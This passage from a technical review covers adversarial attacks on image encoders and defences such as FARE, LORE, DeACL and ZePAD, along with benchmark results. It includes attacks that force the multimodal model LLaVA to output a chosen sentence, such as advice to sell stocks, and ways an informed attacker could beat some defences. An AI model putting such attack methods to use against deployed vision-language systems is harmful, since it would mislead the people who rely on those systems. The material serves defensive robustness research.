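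VETO, their own method, disrupts the editor's attention to the photograph instead. With a budget of only 4 levels, it reduced the success rate of edits on FLUX.2 to 6%, though cropping or JPEG compression could weaken it substantially. A version designed to survive processing used a budget of 8 levels, but after compression and resizing, edits still succeeded 55% as often as on unprotected photographs.

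These failures are weak evidence that encoders are robust, because an attacker who targets a known encoder computes the perturbation last, whereas the artist has to compute it before knowing what will be done to the picture.

### When nobody is attacking

An encoder's fragility may do little harm when nobody is attacking it. Random noise almost never points in the most damaging directions, and DINOv2 coped well with ordinary blur and compression. So someone searching their own holiday photographs has little reason to worry about adversarial examples.

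A search that uses the encoder's gradients can find harmful changes even when no one intends harm. Engineers run such a search when they train an image generator to score well on a learned metric. Training rewards any change that improves the score, including changes that mean nothing to a person.

To see which images CLIP encodes similarly, Croce and colleagues started with a grey image and adjusted its pixels to bring its code closer to that of a chosen photograph. This produced only noise, but the same procedure with an adversarially trained CLIP produced a recognisable version of the photograph. Salvatore and colleagues' search for images that matched a phrase also produced noise.

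AdvDM is a partial example because it was designed to disrupt a generator. Still, its designers targeted the denoiser, and according to Xue and colleagues, the search found the encoder's weakness instead.

The searches by Croce and colleagues and by Salvatore and colleagues could change every pixel freely. Fawzi and colleagues' results for classifiers suggest that a generator that can produce only realistic images has less room to exploit a metric's errors. Engineers can also discourage noise by penalising pixel error alongside the learned metric.

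The objection therefore holds for systems that receive only ordinary inputs, but not when someone optimises images against the code, even with good intentions. These examples don't show how much damage such optimisation does when engineers train a generator in practice.

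## Training encoders to be robust before the task is known

The publisher of an encoder can't know every task that other people will use it for. If training could make its codes stable anyway, training the encoder once would protect every head, search engine and chatbot that relies on them. But this training may stop attacks designed only to change the code and still fail against an attack aimed at a particular head.

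### What adversarial training does to codes

Early evidence that training can stabilise codes came from classifiers. Adversarial training replaces each training image with the most harmful altered version that PGD can find within the budget:

$$\min_{f,h}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \text{loss}\big(h(f(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

This objective rewards stable answers but has no term for the codes. Engstrom and colleagues studied its effect on the codes of a ResNet-50, limiting the Euclidean size of each change.

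One experiment adjusted a photograph, with no limit on the change, until its code was close to that of an unrelated target image. The adjusted photograph often still looked like the original when the encoder was an ordinary network, but came to look like the target when the network had been adversarially trained. When the change was limited, the ordinary network's code could still get close to the target's. The adversarially trained network's code could not until the limit was much larger than the one used in training, so training had affected how the network responded to changes larger than those it was trained on.

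The codes also became approximately reversible. Engstrom and colleagues started from random noise and searched for an image with the same code as an original image. The result resembled the original, even for kinds of object absent from the training images. Images with similar codes now tended to look alike, so excessive invariance had also decreased.

Much of this evidence consists of example pictures, and the training used labels. But both networks used the same design and the same set of photographs, so neither the design nor the photographs make unstable codes inevitable.

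### Keeping the codes where they were

Without labels, the obvious way to make an encoder robust is to penalise how far an attack moves an image's latent code. Each method also needs something to stop the encoder from giving every image the same code, which would minimise the penalty. Cemgil and colleagues' smooth encoder keeps the ELBO for this purpose. Contrastive methods can treat the attacked image as another view of the original, but Kowalczuk and colleagues point out that these methods require training a large encoder from scratch.

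It takes far less computing to start with a finished encoder and use its own codes as the reference. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, did this with a method called FARE. If $f_0$ is the original CLIP image encoder and $f$ is the copy in training, FARE minimises

$$L(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|f(x+\delta) - f_0(x)\|^2$$

This single term keeps the new codes stable under attack and close to the old ones. Because the attacker may leave the image unchanged, the new clean code lies within $\sqrt{L(x)}$ of the old one. By the triangle inequality, an attack can move the new code at most $2\sqrt{L(x)}$ from its clean position.

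The familiar codes are what allow an engineer to swap the new encoder into an existing system. Suppose a yes-or-no linear head, trained on the old codes, has weights $w$ and a margin $m$ on some image. With the new encoder, an attack can change its score by at most $\|w\|\sqrt{L(x)}$ from the old clean score. The head therefore keeps its old answer if

$$\sqrt{L(x)} < \frac{m}{\|w\|}$$

This is the same margin condition, applied to a head that nobody has retrained. For example, if $L(x)$ is 0.25 and the head's safe distance is 0.8, the answer can't change. The condition explains the design, but in practice it doesn't guarantee any particular answer, because PGD only estimates the worst case and training lowers $L$ only on the training images.

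TeCoA, the main alternative to FARE, uses labels to train CLIP to match attacked ImageNet photographs to the right class names. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that this may distort the codes of anything outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They also note that the training depends only on the angle between codes, so their lengths can drift, and a language model that reads CLIP's codes may rely on those lengths.

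FARE was trained on ImageNet photographs without labels, using about 0.2% of the computing that the original CLIP needed. The table shows average accuracy on 13 other image collections, where images are classified by matching them to class names. It also shows LLaVA's average score on two captioning and two question-answering tasks, with only its encoder replaced.

| Encoder (training budget) | Images: clean | 2 levels | 4 levels | LLaVA: clean | 4 levels |
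|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 76.2 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA (4 levels) | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% | 55.2 | 24.0 |
| FARE (2 levels) | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% | 71.1 | 20.1 |
| FARE (4 levels) | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% | 65.0 | 26.3 |

The attacker had full access to the hardened encoder and targeted either the class scores or LLaVA's output. The improvement therefore holds against an attacker who knows both the defence and the task, though LLaVA still loses more than half its score at 4 levels.

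One of the 13 collections, PCAM, inflates the averages. It has only two classes of tissue image, and FARE trained at 4 levels scored 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% under attack, which is no better than guessing. Without PCAM, FARE's average at 4 levels drops to 31.0%, about the same as TeCoA's, so its clear advantage is in clean accuracy.

Robust training reduced accuracy on unattacked images much more for some datasets than for others. Accuracy fell from 99.3% to 96.0% on STL10's everyday objects, from 77.9% to 63.8% on car models, and from 62.6% to 18.3% on satellite images. The last drop would remove most of CLIP's value to someone who uses it for satellite images. LLaVA also became worse at telling whether an object was present in a picture.

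FARE did much better when the attacker tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks. Schlarmann and colleagues tested six sentences on 25 images each, with 10,000 steps per attack. With pixel changes of up to 4 levels, the original LLaVA produced the chosen sentence every time, and the version with a FARE encoder trained at 4 levels never did. Forcing a particular sentence is harder than spoiling a caption, so a moderately stable encoder may be enough to prevent it.

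### Reducing the clean cost

The FARE objective doesn't distinguish between a clean code that has drifted and a code that an attack has moved. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, found that clean accuracy dropped sharply early in FARE's training, especially with large budgets. Their method minimises the same loss but puts a separate limit on the drift of the clean code:

$$\|f(x) - f_0(x)\|^2 \le \rho\,\|f_0(x)\|^2$$

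A small second network sets a penalty for each image and raises it when the image's code breaks the limit. Training alternates between updating the encoder and updating these penalties. A larger $\rho$ allows more robustness but lowers clean accuracy.

Khodabandeh and colleagues prove that the limit keeps the cosine similarity between an image's code and any other vector within $2\sqrt{\rho}$ of its original value. Even at $\rho = 0.1$, a setting they used, the similarity can change by up to 0.63, while CLIP's similarity between a photograph and a matching phrase is often only about 0.3. The bound is therefore too loose to guarantee the good clean accuracy, which must come from how training behaves in practice.

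On the same 13 collections, with a smaller CLIP encoder and a training budget of 4 levels, LORE averaged 50.2% accuracy on clean images, compared with 44.7% for FARE. Under attack at 4 levels, LORE averaged 22.5% and FARE 18.2%. The original encoder scored 64.0% on clean images, so LORE recovered only about a quarter of the clean accuracy that FARE had lost.

*Sim-CLIP* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) replaces FARE's Euclidean distance with the angle between the clean and attacked codes, both computed by the encoder being trained. At each step, the method holds one code fixed while it moves the other, then swaps their roles. This is meant to keep all the codes from becoming the same. Unlike FARE, Sim-CLIP has no term that ties the codes to the original encoder's, so FARE's argument for replacing the original encoder with the new one doesn't apply.

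Hossain and Imteaj argue that Euclidean distance works badly in many dimensions. But for two codes $u$ and $v$ of length 1,

$$\|u-v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u,v)$$

so the two measures differ only in how they treat length, whatever the number of dimensions.

Hossain and Imteaj's results give little sign that the angle is a better choice. They report that LLaVA's captions for attacked COCO photographs scored 90.3 with Sim-CLIP and 83.5 with FARE, at a budget of 4 levels. But Schlarmann and colleagues measured only 40.9 for FARE on the same task and budget, so Hossain and Imteaj's attack was probably much weaker. On six image collections where their scores for FARE nearly match the original ones, Sim-CLIP and FARE differ by less than two points, and each is ahead on some.

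### Stable under one attack and fragile under another

All this might suggest that an encoder-level repair mostly works, if one accepts some loss of clean accuracy. The main warning comes from Kowalczuk and colleagues, who tested a similar method, DeACL, on three kinds of task. DeACL fine-tunes a copy $f$ of an existing encoder $f_0$ to minimise

$$d\big(f(x), f_0(x)\big) + 2\,d\big(f(x_{\text{adv}}), f(x)\big)$$

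where $d$ measures the angle between codes and $x_{\text{adv}}$ is an altered image. The first term preserves the clean codes and the second makes them stable.

A DINO transformer was hardened with DeACL on ImageNet photographs and then frozen, and linear heads were trained on top of it. One attack moved the encoder's codes as far as possible, and the other targeted the head's output. Each cell in the table gives the result for the original encoder, followed by the result for the hardened one.

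| Task | Clean | Attack on the codes | Attack on the head's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 94% → 91% | 1% → 73% | 0% → 2% |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 76% → 72% | 0% → 55% | 0% → 3% |
| STL10, accuracy | 98% → 97% | 0% → 83% | 0% → 23% |
| Segmentation, varied scenes (ADE20k) | 27% → 24% | 1% → 14% | 1% → 1% |
| Segmentation, city streets (CityScapes) | 45% → 36% | 6% → 31% | 6% → 3% |
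| Segmentation, everyday objects (PASCAL VOC) | 56% → 51% | 6% → 30% | 0% → 2% |
| Depth, error (lower is better) | 0.61 → 0.68 | 1.28 → 0.92 | 1.79 → 1.71 |

On CIFAR-10, an attacker who knows the task can still defeat the DeACL encoder almost completely by attacking the head, although the attack on the codes alone would suggest that DeACL had largely repaired it. Most of the gain against the attack on the codes came in the first 10 passes through the data, and accuracy under the attack on the head barely changed over 100 passes, except on STL10.

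Both results can be true because the largest displacement isn't necessarily the most harmful one. Suppose a hardened encoder is $f(x_1,x_2) = (12x_1,\,10x_2)$ and an attacker can change the input by a vector of length 0.1. The head uses only the second coordinate of the code, with a weight of 1 and a margin of 0.8. The attacker moves the code farthest by changing $x_1$, which shifts it by 1.2 but doesn't affect the head's answer. Changing $x_2$ shifts the code by only 1, but that is enough to overcome the margin and flip the answer.

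Attacks on an unprotected encoder move its codes so far that some of the displacement usually falls along the directions a head uses. This is probably why Pulfer and colleagues' task-agnostic attacks did almost as much damage as attacks on the head. DeACL seems to have removed this accidental damage, but it did not make the codes stable enough to stay within the heads' margins when an attack targets the head.

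The 73% figure still matters for an attacker who doesn't know what the head does. But an attacker who can guess the task could train a substitute head on the public encoder and attack that, so keeping the real head secret may not help much.

Kowalczuk and colleagues blame the mismatch between the photographs used for hardening and those used for testing. STL10, the exception in the table, supports this explanation because it consists of ImageNet photographs. So does Nern and colleagues' finding that an encoder hardened on ImageNet was much less stable on CIFAR-10. The test was also severe because its attacks had a budget of 8 levels, while DeACL's training used a budget of 4. Kowalczuk and colleagues describe DeACL's altered images as coming from attacks on the original encoder. If so, training never searches for weaknesses that the new encoder develops.

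### Has later work closed the gap?

In the most relevant later test, Khodabandeh and colleagues hardened DINOv2 and attacked it through a fixed ImageNet classification head. The table shows results for the larger of their two encoders.

| Method (training budget) | Clean | 4 levels | 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE (4 levels) | 78.3% | 44.0% | 6.5% |
| LORE (4 levels) | 80.2% | 49.6% | 11.2% |
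| FARE (8 levels) | 69.4% | 44.1% | 16.0% |
| LORE (8 levels) | 80.5% | 48.5% | 21.8% |

Even these newer methods, when trained at 4 levels, mostly fail against attacks of 8 levels, so much of DeACL's collapse may come from the doubled budget rather than a flaw specific to it. Training at 8 levels helps, and with LORE it doesn't lower clean accuracy compared with training at 4, but the encoder still misclassifies nearly four in five attacked photographs.

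At budgets up to about 4 levels, the gap is narrower than it was for classification and captioning. These DINOv2 results are for the same collection used for hardening, which is the easy case according to Kowalczuk and colleagues. FARE's 34.6% on CIFAR-10 at 4 levels suggests that some robustness carries over to unfamiliar images. Neither FARE nor LORE provides a comparable test for segmentation and depth, so Kowalczuk and colleagues' near-zero segmentation scores remain the best guide there.

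Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest that developers may have to harden an encoder separately for each intended task. That could work, but it would mean giving up on a single fix that also covers tasks nobody has thought of yet.

### Repairing VAEs

For VAEs, the smooth encoder and the self-consistent AVAE already showed that training can stabilise the codes without knowing the task, with mixed results on balanced tasks. Other methods change the codes' overall distribution. Willetts and colleagues penalise total correlation, which measures how much the numbers in a code depend on one another:

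$$\text{TC} = D_{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)$$

Here $q(z)$ is the average of the encoder's clouds over all images. The penalty comes from research on disentanglement, which tries to make each number in the code represent a separate property, such as size or position. But Willetts and colleagues used it because it widens the clouds so that they overlap more, which should force similar codes to stand for similar images. It also harms reconstructions less than raising β does.

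On pictures of simple shapes, chairs and faces, a stronger penalty made it harder for attacks to match a target's code, although in many cases an extreme penalty reversed some of the gain. Disentanglement barely improved, so it didn't cause the benefit. It is unclear why giving each image a wider distribution of codes should stabilise the encoder on images outside the training set, where the objective still doesn't constrain it.

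The Seatbelt-VAE adds several levels of code to recover the lost image quality. A simple chain of levels didn't help, perhaps because its decoder read only the bottom level and an attacker could target that level alone. The Seatbelt-VAE's decoder reads every level. In one example, an attacker altered a photograph of Hugh Jackman to make the model reconstruct it as Anna Wintour. The ordinary VAE's reconstruction looked like Wintour, the version with only the penalty produced neither face, and the Seatbelt-VAE still produced Jackman.

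The attacker had full access to the defended model, but the attacks may not have been strong. GRILL, a later attack, did far more damage to NVAE, another VAE with many levels, than an older attack had. Willetts and colleagues also report better protection for downstream task heads.

Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, leave training alone and correct the code afterwards. A VAE's decoder implies an exact distribution of codes for any image:

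$$p(z|x) \propto p(x|z)\,p(z)$$

If an attack barely changes the image, the distribution over codes that could have produced the image should barely change either, even when the encoder's output changes sharply. The defence uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which starts from the encoder's code and repeatedly proposes small moves, favouring codes from which the decoder would be likely to produce the image. This lets the VAE's decoder, which is smoother, correct its less stable encoder.

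Kuzina and colleagues bound the distance between the attacked image's code distribution after correction and the encoder's distribution for the clean image. The bound has three terms. The first comes from stopping the sampling early and shrinks with more sampling. The second comes from the attack's change to the exact code distribution and shrinks with smaller attacks. The third is the encoder's ordinary error on the clean image, which more sampling and smaller attacks don't reduce, so the correction can't guarantee a close match if the encoder was inaccurate to begin with.

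They report consistent improvements on digits, clothing and faces. The defence needs no retraining, but it has to run the decoder many times for each image, so it loses much of the convenience of a fast encoder. More importantly, they assume that the attacker has no access to the correction step. This is generous for a published defence, since an attacker could include the sampling in the search. Even when the attack didn't include the sampling, resampling the codes gave NVAE little protection against GRILL.

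A mathematical guarantee avoids this problem because it holds against every attacker, informed or not. Rearranging the bound in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, where $a$ and $b$ limit the Lipschitz constants of the decoder and encoder, shows that the reconstructions of the clean and altered images are more likely than not to stay within $r$ of each other if

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{1}{b}\sqrt{\frac{r^2}{2a^2} - 4\|\sigma\|^2}$$

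With $a = b = 1$, $r = 4$ and $\|\sigma\| = 0.5$, this allows a change of length 2.6. For a head that uses the mean code, only $b$ matters, and an answer is safe if $b\|\delta\| < m/\|w\|$.

Such guarantees are hard to extend to large photographs. Changing all 150,528 values by 8 levels gives $\delta$ a length of about 12, so if the head's safe distance is 1, the encoder's constant must be below 0.08. The encoder would have to separate classes well while its output changed very little in response to any change of that length, including changes that alter what the picture shows.

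SRL-VAE, the method in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025), uses adversarial training. It improves both robustness and image quality, which is encouraging because it suggests that adversarial training needn't make a generator's encoder worse at its ordinary task, as it does with CLIP. But good images don't show that a classification head using those codes would stay accurate under an attack designed to change its output.

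### Protecting an encoder without replacing it

Two defences from 2026 try to protect systems that already use a public encoder. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) describes ZePAD, a system that combines three encoders. Two are public encoders that the defender fine-tunes on labelled adversarial images. The defender trains the third on clean local data to preserve accuracy on unattacked images.

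Each encoder has its own head, and the system averages their answers with weights that depend on confidence. If a head's highest class probability is $p$, its weight is proportional to

$$p\,e^{3(p-0.5)}$$

A head with 90% confidence counts about six times as much as one with 50%. The third encoder is meant to be more confident on clean images, and the two hardened ones on attacked images.

With public encoders trained on ImageNet and heads for STL10, ZePAD raised average clean accuracy from 63.7% to 80.6%. Under Zhou and colleagues' universal perturbations, with a budget of 10 levels, accuracy rose from 36.0% to 71.0%. The clean improvement is expected, because ZePAD adds an encoder trained on local data and is compared with a single frozen encoder. ZePAD doesn't always achieve "zero sacrifice", since in one comparison against pairs of public encoders, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by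 1.9 points on average and by more than 6 points for one pair.

Lei and colleagues tested what they call a white-box attacker, who knows which two public encoders the system uses but, as they describe it, doesn't have the local encoder or the heads. The extra knowledge didn't help the attacker much. On four of the six datasets, average accuracy under attack was higher than when the attacker lacked this knowledge, though the two settings also used different encoders.

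A better-informed attacker could exploit the confidence rule. Suppose an attack makes the unprotected third encoder's head 100% confident in a wrong answer, while the other two heads predict the right one with 60% confidence each. The wrong head then gets about 73% of the total weight and determines the result. The attacker would need a copy of the local encoder or a good substitute, but a defence that depends on keeping that encoder secret isn't robust in the same sense as FARE.

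The dithering defence from Belousov and colleagues changes the image instead of the encoder. It needs no labels or retraining, so of these methods it comes closest to a repair that anyone can apply for any task. Besides the classification and search results, they report that dithering followed by blur lowered the small DINOv2's clean segmentation score from 79.3% to 72.1% but raised its score under the SIA attack from 21.3% to 64.6%.

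Larger encoders tolerated dithering better. A DINOv2 encoder with 300 million parameters scored 88.9 in image search under SIA with dithering alone, as high as its score on clean images without any defence. PaliGemma gained less. Dithering raised its accuracy on questions about numbers from 32.4% to 55.9% under SIA, but lowered it from 72.7% to 62.9% on clean images. Of these models, only the small encoder had a matching test against an attacker who expected the dithering.

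The small encoder's good result against an informed attacker is also doubtful, partly because the attack left out the blur. In addition, when the attack applied the dithering at every step, it stopped working even on the undefended encoder, whose accuracy rose from 0.4% to 91.6%. The straight-through estimator evidently gives a poor gradient here, so an attack that used a better approximation, or a search without gradients, might do considerably more damage.
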